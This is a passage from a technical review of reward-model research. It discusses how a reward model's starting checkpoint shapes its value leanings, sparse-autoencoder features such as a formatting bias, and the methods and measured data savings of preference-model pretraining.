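- IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions;
- the number of parameters.

This combination raised coverage by 18% on average for k from 5 to 10, compared with the single benchmark that had the highest correlation. The features closely match RewardBench's own categories, which include safety and a Reasoning category that is mostly coding. Predicting results on a different benchmark would probably require different features. The gain may also be overstated, because the researchers used cross-validation to choose the regression's settings but then fitted it to all 40 models and measured coverage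 on those same models. A fairer test would be to predict the ranking of checkpoints released afterwards.

They then added information about pretraining data. Few publishers disclose what their models trained on, so the researchers estimated it. They took a million documents from SlimPajama, an open pretraining dataset, with 200,000 each from code repositories, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange. For each document they calculated a presence score, which is the average log-probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it:

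presence score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token i | earlier tokens)

N is at most 2,048 here because they used only the beginning of long documents. A model that has trained on a document, or on many like it, should assign its tokens higher probability and give it a higher score. Adding the average score for each category to the five features cut the regression's mean absolute error from 3.2% to 1.7%.

This is a large improvement, but it is weak evidence that particular data makes a better reward model. A stronger language model will predict most documents better even if it has never trained on them. The researchers also computed the scores for only some of the models and reused the largest model's scores for relatives trained on the same amount of data. The new features could work partly as a label for the family, and the regression may just have learned that Qwen2.5 models do well. Developers can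 use these predictors to cut 40 candidates to perhaps five or ten, but they still have to put those through reward training.

### "Love" and "Freedom"

Two reward models with similar accuracy can still rank responses differently. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in ten open reward models. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2.

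One developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama-based model ranked "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring entries were largely violent words and slurs for the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code for the Llama-based one.

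The researchers also compared the full rankings of all ten models. Sharing a base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how similar two rankings were, but this figure may overstate the base model's influence because it overlapped with other traits. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked 2nd, 3rd and 5th on RewardBench, while every Llama-based model had 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th. When the researchers entered base model, developer, size and RewardBench rank into one regression, rank accounted for nearly all of the explained variance, and the effect of base model was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. A stepwise analysis kept base model as a second factor, but with a weight of 0.05, compared with 0.69 for rank.

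The following year, Christian and colleagues provided better evidence by testing specific values. They used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled of words for agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship". For this test they scored only the dictionary words instead of the whole vocabulary, which let them use 54 prompts. Half asked for the best thing, in various phrasings, and half asked for the worst.

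On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts, so the difference can't be explained by one family scoring certain words highly regardless of the prompt.

The differences between the two families had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning that the averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart. If both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.4 would mean that a random draw from the higher group exceeded one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference, so the two families overlap a great deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma-based models' top ten had five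 communion words and no agency words.

The researchers also tested words for five moral concerns. On prompts asking for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. On prompts asking for the worst thing, only the difference for care clearly reversed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher on both kinds of prompt, which looks more like a bias toward certain words than a moral leaning.

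### Tracing the difference to pretraining

These ten reward models came from several developers and differed in their training, so the comparison alone could not show where the leaning began. Christian and colleagues then measured the probability that two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave to each of 82 agency and communion nouns as the answer to the same prompts. The chat checkpoints showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal on negative prompts. The base checkpoints did too, so the difference existed before either company trained its model to be an assistant.

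They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. They started from the formula for the policy that would maximize the reward under a KL penalty. For a prompt x and a response y, with π₁ as the starting model and π₂ as the trained one, it is:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

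r(x, y) = β × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + c(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it does not affect how the answers rank. For almost any two models π₁ and π₂, the formula gives the reward that would have turned π₁ into π₂, even if π₂ was not trained from π₁. With Gemma as π₁ and Llama as π₂, the highest-scoring answers are those whose probability under Llama is highest relative to their probability under Gemma.

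The raw log-ratio has a practical flaw. If one model gives a junk token a probability of one in a trillion and the other gives it one in a billion, the log-ratio is 6.9, although neither model would ever write it. The researchers therefore multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ × (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p and q are the probabilities under the first and second model. A word that goes from 2% to 40% scores about 0.63, while the junk token scores almost zero. To check the method, the researchers trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". The weighted score ranked all ten words at the top.

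For Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score, at 0.50. "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39, just above the asterisks that mark bold text. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pairing, and the gap generally grew with model size, so larger models from the two companies differed more on this question, at least for the single prompt tested.

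In the earlier token search, Christian and colleagues (2025) also reported that most of the ten reward models gave higher scores to words that are more common in English. This is partly because positive words are common, but when the prompt asked for "the worst thing ever", the effect remained in eight of the ten models after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. Language models are trained to give likely words a high probability, but a reward model has no obvious reason to score them higher. The researchers suggest that the effect comes from pretraining, though they did not test this directly.

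### How much preference data does it take to shrink the gap?

Christian and colleagues isolated the effect of the starting checkpoint by training their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and the chat checkpoint of Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. They trained one pair of models on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, and other pairs on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback, a separate collection of about 850,000. Each run used the Bradley–Terry loss for two epochs. Every 1,000 updates, they saved the model and scored its whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing ever" prompt.

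In the Skywork runs, the gap between the Gemma and Llama families was widest at the first checkpoint and narrowed over the next few. Scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. The rankings settled about a third of the way through training, but part of the gap remained.

In the Unified Feedback runs, the final gap shrank as the models were trained on more comparisons, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to remove most of it. The source of the data made little difference. HelpSteer2-Preference is smaller than the smallest of these datasets, so a reward model trained on it alone would probably keep much of the inherited difference.

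Two other results suggest that 100,000 comparisons is not a general threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 3B Instruct, which favored communion more strongly than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not narrow during the Skywork run and remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. The researchers also found a striking gap between two public reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, even after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method was designed to preserve the model's ability to generate text and may also have preserved its leanings.

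The training method may have made the bias look more durable than it would usually be. The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. This limits how far the model can move from its starting checkpoint. Updating every weight might erase more of the difference with the same data, but the paper does not test this. Larger datasets also meant more updates, from about 1,600 with 13,000 comparisons to about 13,000 with 106,000, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of more data from the effect of more updates. However, the early plateau in the Skywork runs suggests that extra passes over the same comparisons would not have closed the gap.

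Researchers can extend the test to more preference data without training new models, because the *Skywork-Reward-V2* series includes public reward models built from both Llama 3 and Qwen3 checkpoints and trained on millions of comparisons. Scoring their vocabularies on the same prompts would show whether the difference persists at that scale.

### Does the leaning reach the policy?

Preference datasets consist mostly of full replies, so they give a reward model little direct information about whether "Love" is a better one-word answer than "Freedom". Preferences inherited from the base model are likely to be strongest where the training data has few relevant examples, so the experiments may have found close to the largest effect there is. Full replies to ordinary questions differ in accuracy, completeness and tone, which the preference data does cover, and those differences could easily outweigh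 a slight preference for agency.

The 2025 study by Christian and colleagues found similar patterns in longer answers, using an automated search to build high-scoring responses of several tokens. But these strings were optimized to score well, and a policy would not normally write them. Comparing single tokens across families is also difficult because each family splits words differently. For example, the answers that Llama favored over Gemma included "Un" and "Cur", which are only the beginnings of words.

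The larger gap in the evidence is that Christian and colleagues did not train a policy. They argue that a policy would pick up the reward model's leaning because reinforcement learning pushes it toward the highest-scoring answers, which differ between families. This is plausible because even small score differences can have large effects when the KL penalty is weak. They also cite a concurrent study by Murthy and colleagues (2026), which followed language models through reinforcement learning and found that value differences between base models narrowed but did not disappear. However, those policies started from different base models, so the differences could have persisted regardless of the reward model.

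A direct test would be to train the same policy twice, once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one, and compare what the two policies write. This is awkward with PPO. Malik and colleagues avoided reward models whose tokenizer differed from the policy's because the setup is complicated, and a mismatch in lineage can lower the policy's quality for other reasons. Best-of-n sampling would be much easier. One policy could write 16 answers to each of a few hundred open questions, such as requests for career advice, and each reward model would select the answer it scored highest. If the answers selected by the Gemma-based model talked more about family and those selected by the Llama-based model talked more about independence, the leaning would matter in practice. If the selected answers were about the same, the leaning would be mostly limited to one-word answers.

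### Which features does a reward model inherit?

The value experiments show that something carries over from the checkpoint, but not how. One possible explanation is that reward training creates few new concepts and mostly reuses the language model's existing ones, changing how much each counts toward the score. Logan Riggs (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, proposed this for a reward model built on GPT-J, an open language model with about 6 billion parameters, but called it "an unsubstantiated hypothesis".

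A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a model's hidden state as a combination of a few of many thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as a web address or an apology. Riggs found features in the reward model that lowered the score for web addresses, repeated text and the phrase "I don't know", and others that raised it for thanks and for admitting a mistake. But the autoencoders were trained only on the reward model, and Riggs did not compare its features with GPT-J's, so the results do not show which features GPT-J already had.

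The feature for web addresses illustrates how pretraining and preference data could combine. Any model pretrained on web text can recognize a web address, but the penalty for including one very likely came from the preference comparisons. One reader of the study counted 940 pairs in which only the worse response had an address, and 199 in which only the better response did.

*SparseRM* (2025) gives more direct evidence that useful features exist in a language model before reward training. It uses a sparse autoencoder to pick out the model's preference-related features, then trains only a single-layer head on them. The resulting small reward models predicted preferences accurately from limited data. A head this simple cannot create new concepts, so the information it uses must already be in the language model.

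Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SteerRM*, tested whether features from a base checkpoint remain after reward training. They applied sparse autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the Llama 3.1 8B base checkpoint to reward models descended from it. The autoencoders reconstructed the reward models' hidden states well in the first ten layers. In later layers, the reconstruction errors grew by orders of magnitude. They conclude that reward training leaves the lower layers largely unchanged and reshapes the upper ones.

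The result for the lower layers is convincing, because an autoencoder trained on one model would not fit another whose features had changed much. The result for the upper layers is harder to interpret. Some of the reward models started from Llama's Instruct checkpoint, so ordinary post-training could have caused part of the change. Riggs also got poor results in the upper layers with autoencoders trained on the reward model itself, which suggests that those layers are harder to reconstruct in general.

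Sun and colleagues then looked for features that respond to formatting. They generated 500 pairs of identically worded responses, one with Markdown formatting (headings, bold text and lists) and the other without, and selected the ten features that differed most consistently between the two versions. Most of the leading candidates were in the second to fourth layers, and one responded to the asterisks around bold text.

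After finding these features in one reward model, the researchers switched off the same ten in five others from the Llama 3.1 8B lineage. They tested the models on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark in which a wrong but well-formatted answer competes with a correct plain one. Accuracy rose in all five, by 1.3 to 28.4 points. The reward model that started from the base checkpoint gained the least, and formatting had misled it less than its Instruct-based counterpart before the features were switched off. The researchers attribute the shared features to the models' architecture, but a simpler explanation is that all six reward models also share pretrained weights.

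The reward models inherited these features from their shared ancestor, but each developer's later training led them to use the features very differently. Tulu 3's reward model gained the most, with its accuracy on the hard pairs rising from 33.9% to 62.3%. On pairs in which both answers had the same formatting, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 63.4%, so it had been using some of the same features to judge quality. Another reward model, trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, lost only 0.1 points on the pairs with matching formatting.

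Values may work in a similar way. Every large language model can represent both freedom and love, but families seem to differ in how heavily they weight each concept at the start of reward training. Changing the weight of an existing concept should take less data than learning a new one, which would explain why more comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but not why the same comparisons did not shift Qwen's preferences.

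## How is preference-model pretraining done?

Human comparisons are expensive, and a developer may be able to afford only a few thousand. Websites already hold many millions of similar judgments, because their users vote on answers and undo bad edits. Preference-model pretraining (PMP) trains the future reward model on those judgments first. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method at Anthropic, an AI company. Their reward models went through three stages:

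language-model pretraining → PMP → preference fine-tuning

The PMP datasets had millions of comparison pairs, while the fine-tuning datasets had thousands or tens of thousands. The researchers started from seven base checkpoints with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, which they had pretrained on 400 billion tokens. That text already included material from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, two of the three PMP sources, so for those two, PMP mostly added judgments rather than new text.

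### Turning votes into comparisons

Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer sites, many of them technical. Users vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can accept one answer. Askell and colleagues gave each answer a score:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote count scored −1. The researchers picked two answers with different scores for each question and skipped questions without such a pair. This gave them 5.8 million training pairs.

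Suppose the accepted answer to a question has 15 upvotes and another answer has 3. The first scores log₂(16) + 1 = 5 and the second scores log₂(4) = 2, so the first is the better answer in the pair. Only the order of the scores matters, so a pair with scores of 5 and 4 would count just as much.

The score is logarithmic, so ratios between vote counts matter more than differences. Two unaccepted answers with 0 and 1 upvotes can form a pair, but two with 11 and 21 cannot, because both score 4. Acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the votes. Most answers on these sites get few votes, so a single reader probably decided which answer ranked higher in many of the pairs.

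Narrow margins like this don't seem to do much harm. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger version of PMP, sorted Stack Exchange pairs into four groups by the difference in votes and trained a separate reward model on each. The model trained on differences of one or two votes scored lowest on RewardBench, at 79.9 against 84.2 to 85.5 for the others, but highest on RM-Bench, at 75.2 against 71.1 to 73.6.

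The second source was Reddit. The two samples in each pair had the same post and comment thread and differed only in the final comment. The sample whose final comment had more upvotes counted as better. Askell and colleagues removed comments by bots and used only about 50 communities that they believed had good discussions, such as askscience and AskHistorians. They excluded AmItheAsshole, where users judge who behaved badly in a dispute, because it overlaps with one of their test datasets. This produced 1.1 million pairs. Upvotes are a rough guide to quality, partly because early comments have more time to collect them, and Askell and colleagues describe no correction for this.

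Another 1.4 million pairs came from Wikipedia, which keeps every earlier version of its pages. Some edits are marked as reverting suspected vandalism, such as misleading or irrelevant text. For each of these edits, the researchers paired the text from before and after the revert and labeled the restored version as better. They kept only the sections that the edit had changed, which made the texts much shorter. Unlike the other pairs, which rank answers on a long scale of vote counts, these compare a damaged text with its restored version.

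The researchers also combined all three sources into a "Mix" of 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange. The choice of source may not change the final reward model much. They fine-tuned one model after PMP on Reddit and another after PMP on Stack Exchange, and combining the two raised accuracy on summaries by only about half a point.

### Binarization

Askell and colleagues did not train on these pairs as they were. They first split each one into two separate judgments, a step called binarization. If A is the better text and B the worse, the ranked pair "A over B" becomes:

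- GOOD:A over BAD:A
- BAD:B over GOOD:B

In the Stack Exchange example, A is the question with the accepted answer and B is the same question with the other answer. The first new pair contains two copies of A, one with the label GOOD in front and one with BAD, and training raises the score of the copy labeled GOOD. The second pair contains two copies of B labeled the same way, and training raises the score of the copy labeled BAD. The loss is still the Bradley–Terry loss, but the model learns whether a label fits a text and never compares A with B.

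Both halves of a binarized pair contain the same text, so scoring long texts higher in general does not help the model. It can still learn that GOOD is usually the right label for long answers, so binarization does not remove a length bias from the data.

The labels also carry less information than the votes. The answer with 3 upvotes is labeled BAD only because the other answer scored higher. An accepted answer with a single upvote also scores 2, but it is labeled GOOD if the answer it is paired with has no votes. The model therefore has to learn opposite labels for two answers with the same score.

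In preference fine-tuning, the researchers returned to ordinary comparisons between two different texts.

### Training settings

Binarization doubled the Mix to 16.6 million pairs. The researchers trained on each dataset for one epoch in batches of 512 pairs, or about 32,000 updates for the Mix. They limited each text to 1,024 tokens, so this stage covered at most 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as pretraining. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, stayed constant at a tenth of its pretraining value.

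Preference fine-tuning used a learning rate one hundredth of the pretraining value and batches of 32 pairs, so a result reported at 500 pairs comes from a model that has had only about 16 updates.

The models were fine-tuned and tested on seven datasets. One consists of human comparisons of summaries from OpenAI's 2020 project. Another, HellaSwag, asks for the most sensible continuation of a described event. The other five, together called Ethics, cover moral judgments such as whether an action is acceptable. Only the summary comparisons resemble the usual training data for a chatbot's reward model, so averages over all seven datasets are an imperfect guide to how well PMP would work for such a model.

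### Why add a language-modeling loss?

During PMP, the model also kept practicing next-token prediction. The total loss was a weighted sum:

total loss = λ × preference loss + μ × language-modeling loss on the better text

The researchers set both weights to 1. The second term covers every token of the better text, both question and answer. In a binarized pair, the "better" text is the one with the right label. If the researchers applied the formula to binarized pairs as written, the model also learned to predict the worse answer, B, after the label BAD.

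One loss can far outweigh the other even when both have equal weights. The preference loss starts near 0.69 per pair, but a language-modeling loss of 2 per token would come to 600 over a 300-token text if the developer sums the loss over tokens instead of averaging it. In the paper's imitation-learning runs, which used only next-token prediction, the researchers summed it. The description of the combined loss doesn't specify whether they summed or averaged, so anyone copying the recipe has to check the balance of the two terms.

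To test combining the two losses, Askell and colleagues ran PMP on Reddit pairs with different weightings of the losses, then fine-tuned the resulting models on summaries and HellaSwag. They fine-tuned every model with both losses, so only the PMP stage differed.

| Loss during PMP | λ | μ | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PMP | – | – | Baseline |
| Preference loss only | 1 | 0 | Above the baseline with few comparisons, below it with more |
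| Language-modeling loss only | 0 | 1 | About the same as the baseline |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Consistently above the baseline |

They saw the same pattern with their other datasets. Language modeling alone made almost no difference, so the extra Reddit text cannot explain why the combination worked.

The researchers suspect that a model trained only on the preference loss learns shortcuts, such as text length or the frequency of certain words, that predict Reddit votes fairly well but do not transfer to other tasks. Also training the model to predict every token forces it to keep using richer features of the text.

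Wang and colleagues later observed a shortcut of this kind in reward models they trained on Stack Exchange. Very early in training, one model picked the better answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter one. Accuracy when the better answer was shorter rose steadily with more training. This shows that length is one of the first things a model learns from votes, but it doesn't show that a language-modeling loss would prevent the model from learning this shortcut.

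Another possible explanation is that the second loss term prevents forgetting. The model could lose some of its general language ability when trained on enough votes for millions of updates. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) gave this reason for using the same combined loss in *CodePMP*. A researcher could separate the two explanations fairly easily by running PMP with the preference loss alone, then measuring how much worse the model had become at next-token prediction and how closely its scores followed length.

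*CodePMP* tests the combination again on different data. Yu and colleagues ran PMP on pairs of computer programs, fine-tuned the reward model on mathematical reasoning, and used it in best-of-n sampling with 32 to 256 answers per problem. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the combined loss beat the better of the two single losses by 3.8 to 6.8 points. On GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, it led by 0.3 to 2.1 points. The smallest lead could easily be chance, but the combination won in all eight comparisons.

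### The end-of-context token

Askell and colleagues added a special token to the end of every text and read the score at that token, which visibly raised accuracy both with and without PMP. They reused the token that normally marks the start of a text, and noted that many others would have worked. Whenever they fine-tuned with the token, they had also used it in PMP, so the model did not have to learn a new signal halfway through.

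The paper suggests two reasons why a token marking the end of the text helps. First, a few more words can reverse the meaning of a sentence. "You can take these two medicines together" is dangerous advice if the next words should have been "only in hospital". The token shows that the text has ended, so the model can evaluate it as written. Second, without the token, the model also has to estimate at each possible stopping point whether the text is complete, and training pushes it to produce a sensible score at several positions instead of one. The paper does not test these reasons separately.

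### Did binarized data work better than ranked data?

PMP worked better with binarized data than with the original ranked pairs. Averaged over the fine-tuning tests, the advantage was about 5 percentage points after training on 500 comparison pairs and 2 points after 5,000. Results varied considerably between tests.

This surprised some of the researchers, because a reward model's job is to rank responses, and replacing a ranking with two labels seems odd. In the same paper, they had also found that training on comparisons clearly beat imitating good examples on tasks that involved ranking, but made little difference when answers could only be judged right or wrong.

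Their explanation is that a model trained on ranked pairs has to "unscramble" its ranking later. Users of a programming site might reward long answers full of code, while people comparing summaries might prefer short ones. A model that had learned the first ranking would start fine-tuning with many texts in the wrong order, and its first comparisons would go toward correcting that order. Binarized training doesn't teach the model to rank unlabeled texts, because during PMP every text has a label in front of it. The model still learns features that separate good texts from bad ones, and fine-tuning can then set how much each feature counts.

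### Testing the explanation with symbols

Askell and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data, where they could control how much two rankings disagreed. They took all 676 ordered pairs of capital letters, such as AC and PQ, and ranked them at random. Each training text was one pair repeated several times, and the better of two texts was the one whose pair ranked higher. The ranking was the only thing a model could learn from these texts.

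They then made four altered rankings by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. A fifth, binary dataset labeled every symbol in the top half of the original ranking as good and every symbol in the bottom half as bad, in the same format as the real binarized data. They pretrained one model on each of the five datasets, fine-tuned them all on the original ranking, and compared them with a model that skipped this pretraining.

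The amount of disagreement between the rankings can be estimated. After k random swaps, the chance that a given symbol has not moved is about (1 − 2/676)^k. Two symbols that both stayed in place keep their order. If one of them moved to a random position, the order survives two times in three, and if both moved, it survives half the time. Adding up these cases gives the share of pairs that an altered ranking still puts in the right order:

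| Pretraining data | Random swaps | Pairs in the right order (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly scrambled | 10 | 98% |
| Moderately scrambled | 40 | 93% |
| Strongly scrambled | 160 | 77% |
| Very strongly scrambled | 640 | 55% |
| Binary halves | – | 75%, with guesses inside each half |

The more scrambled the ranking used in pretraining was, the more comparisons the model needed to learn the original one. Past a certain point, pretraining was worse than none at all, even though the very strongly scrambled ranking still had slightly more pairs right than wrong.

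The binary dataset transferred about as well as the moderately scrambled ranking, which had 93% of pairs in order, even though its labels contain little information. Half of all pairs have both symbols in the same half of the ranking, and the labels give no order for those, so a model that relied on the labels alone would be right about 75% of the time. The binary labels probably transferred well because they leave out part of the ranking but contain nothing false, so fine-tuning doesn't have to correct errors.

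The experiment shows that having to unscramble a learned ranking can hurt performance, but not that this caused the 5-point difference on real text. Real PMP also teaches the model to recognize features such as factual errors or rudeness, and that ability could remain useful even if the ranking changed. The symbols have no such features, so the experiment probably exaggerates the harm of learning a wrong ranking.

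Another, simpler possible cause is extra training. Binarization doubles the number of pairs, and the researchers trained for one epoch on each dataset. If they also trained the ranked models for one epoch, the binarized models had twice as many updates on the same texts. Training the ranked version for two epochs would show how much of the advantage came from the extra training.

If the explanation is right, ranked pairs should work better when the web votes closely match the preferences the reward model will finally learn, and binarized pairs should work better when they differ. Askell and colleagues accept this, and describe binarization as a compromise for developers who cannot find closely matching data.

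### Pairing human text with model text

Askell and colleagues also tried a version of PMP in which a person wrote the better text and a language model wrote the worse one. They fine-tuned a language model with about 3 billion parameters to imitate the better Reddit comments, then replaced the worse comment in each pair with one from this model. A developer can build pairs this way from any collection of good writing, even if nobody has voted on it.

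PMP on the new pairs gave much better results on HellaSwag than PMP on the usual Reddit pairs, and somewhat better results on summaries. Results on the five Ethics datasets were mixed.

The pattern matches how much of each test dataset was written by language models. They generated all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, but none of the Ethics texts. PMP on these pairs may simply have taught the reward model to recognize machine-written text, as the researchers suspect. That helps on HellaSwag, where the machine-written answer is always wrong. It would help much less with a chatbot, since a reward model in reinforcement learning usually compares two responses from the same policy.

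In another experiment in the paper, the researchers trained models to estimate whether a person or a language model had written each token, then used these estimates to rank possible answers on language benchmarks. The rankings were much worse than those from the language model's own probabilities, which is a further reason for caution.

The mathematics explains why. If human and machine tokens are equally common in the training data, the ideal estimate that a person wrote a token is:

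D = P / (P + Q)

P is the probability that a person would write the token at that point, and Q is the probability that the language model would. If people write a word 20% of the time and the model writes it 10% of the time, D is two thirds. D is also two thirds for a rare word with probabilities of 0.2% and 0.1%, although people are a hundred times less likely to choose it. D therefore measures how the model differs from people, not how natural the word is. Multiplying Q by D / (1 − D) recovers P, and this combined estimate ranked answers better than the language model alone.

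A reward model trained on human-versus-machine pairs could have the same weakness. Its score would partly reflect patterns typical of the language model that wrote the worse texts, and those patterns change with every new model. In *CodePMP*, Yu and colleagues compared several ways of pairing programs and got the best results when a stronger model wrote the better program and a weaker model wrote the worse one. Because models wrote both programs, detecting machine authorship doesn't help identify the better one.

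### Which parts did later projects keep?

Later work has kept the separate stage and the end token. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reused the whole setup a few months later for Anthropic's first chatbots trained with RLHF. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) describes PMP as a crucial first step for the reward model of Alibaba's Qwen chatbots. Qwen's developers started from a pretrained Qwen model the same size as the policy and read the score at an end token. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) also adds one epoch of pretraining before preference fine-tuning and uses a special token for the score.

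*CodePMP* kept the combined loss but not binarization. It uses ordinary pairs and trains the model to score the better program higher than the worse one. *WorldPM* also seems to use ordinary pairs. Wang and colleagues sampled two answers to the same question and trained the model to score the one with more votes higher. Their printed training examples have a chosen and a rejected answer, with no GOOD or BAD label. Their method is less clear than that of *CodePMP* because they also write that they "maintain consistency with their binary preference modeling approach", a reference to the 2021 paper that sounds like binarization.

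The published model's documentation, Qwen's *WorldPM-72B*, supports this reading. Its sample code scores a conversation without adding a label, and a model trained only on labeled texts would not have learned to score unlabeled ones. In the documentation, "binary signals" also means information about which of two responses people preferred, and Wang and colleagues probably used "binary" in the same sense.

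| | Askell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Stack Exchange, Reddit, Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
| Training pairs | 8.3 million, binarized into 16.6 million | About 15 million, not binarized |
| Score for a Stack Exchange answer | Rounded log₂(1 + upvotes), plus 1 if accepted | Upvotes minus downvotes, plus 1 if accepted |
| Language-modeling loss | Yes | None described |
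| Pairs per batch | 512 | About 10,000 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 |
| Where the model reads the score | End-of-context token | End-of-text token |

*WorldPM* improved fine-tuned reward models without binarization. This may be consistent with the 2021 results, in which the advantage of binarized data had already fallen to 2 points by 5,000 comparisons. The smallest dataset that Wang and colleagues used for fine-tuning had about 7,000, and binarization might have made little difference at that size.

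*WorldPM*'s success without a language-modeling loss is harder to explain. Askell and colleagues found that PMP with the preference loss alone did worse than no PMP once the model had enough human comparisons, yet *WorldPM* still helped with far more comparisons. Its batches were about 20 times larger and its starting checkpoints were much stronger, which may have made its models less prone to shortcuts or forgetting. Wang and colleagues describe no run with the language-modeling loss, so adding it might have improved their results further. A developer who repeats the recipe today has good reason to try adding it, since it needs no new data and worked in both studies that tested it.

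## How much human feedback did preference-model pretraining save?

PMP is worthwhile if it lets a developer reach the same accuracy with fewer human comparisons. Askell and colleagues published the first measurements in 2021. Large models trained on only 500 comparison pairs did much better if they had gone through PMP first, and the advantage was smaller at 5,000 pairs. Developers who adopted PMP over the next two years didn't publish results for matching models trained without it, so nearly all the evidence from that period comes from this one set of experiments.

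### The 2021 measurements

The researchers fine-tuned their models on the same comparisons with and without preference-model pretraining. They defined the gain as the difference in accuracy on held-out examples from the same dataset, and averaged it over the summary comparisons, HellaSwag and the five Ethics datasets.

At 500 pairs, PMP on the Mix helped models with more than about 1 billion parameters and did not seem to help smaller ones. At 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The researchers tested no size between 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters, so the threshold could lie anywhere in that range. In the caption of a chart that plots only the 52-billion-parameter model, they report "similar positive results" for smaller models. This seems to contradict the threshold, unless they mean the 2.7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

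Askell and colleagues plotted these gains without printing the averages, which would be hard to interpret anyway because three of the Ethics datasets group their examples and a model gets credit for a group only if all its answers are right. This scoring can magnify an improvement. If a group had four independent examples, raising accuracy on each from 80% to 85% would raise the group score from 41% to 52%. A developer training a chatbot's reward model should not expect the same gain in pairwise accuracy.

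### How many comparisons is a gain worth?

To turn a gain in accuracy into a number of comparisons saved, one needs a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with more data. Bai and colleagues fitted one in 2022 to the helpfulness comparisons they had collected for a chatbot:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 × ln(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 × ln(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. "Log" is read here as the natural logarithm, its meaning elsewhere in the paper. On this curve, doubling the comparisons adds only about one percentage point, so even a small gain from PMP could replace a lot of human work. A model without PMP that trails by g points needs about e^(g/1.5) times as many comparisons to catch up. The table shows this multiple for some hypothetical values of g.

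| Lead from PMP | Multiplier | Comparisons needed to match 500 with PMP | Comparisons needed to match 5,000 with PMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.9 | 970 | 9,700 |
| 2 points | 3.8 | 1,900 | 19,000 |
| 3 points | 7.4 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| 5 points | 28 | 14,000 | 140,000 |

These figures are probably too high, because all of Bai and colleagues' reward models had gone through PMP. If the lead from PMP shrinks as data grows, a model without PMP must improve faster than this curve shows, so it would need less extra data to catch up.

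A shrinking lead in accuracy doesn't have to mean that PMP saves less human work. For example, if the model with PMP leads by 3 points at 500 comparisons and by 1 point at 5,000, and gains about 3.5 points between the two, then the model without PMP gains about 5.5. If each tenfold increase in comparisons adds 5.5 points, the model without PMP needs about 1,800 comparisons to match the other model's accuracy at 500, so PMP would save about 1,300. To match its accuracy at 5,000, the model without PMP needs about 7,600, so PMP would save about 2,600.

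Earlier research had measured transfer in the same way. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared models pretrained on language with models of the same size trained from scratch. They calculated how much more data the second group would need to reach the same loss and called this the effective data transferred. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a power law:

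effective data transferred = k × (fine-tuning data)^α × (parameters)^β

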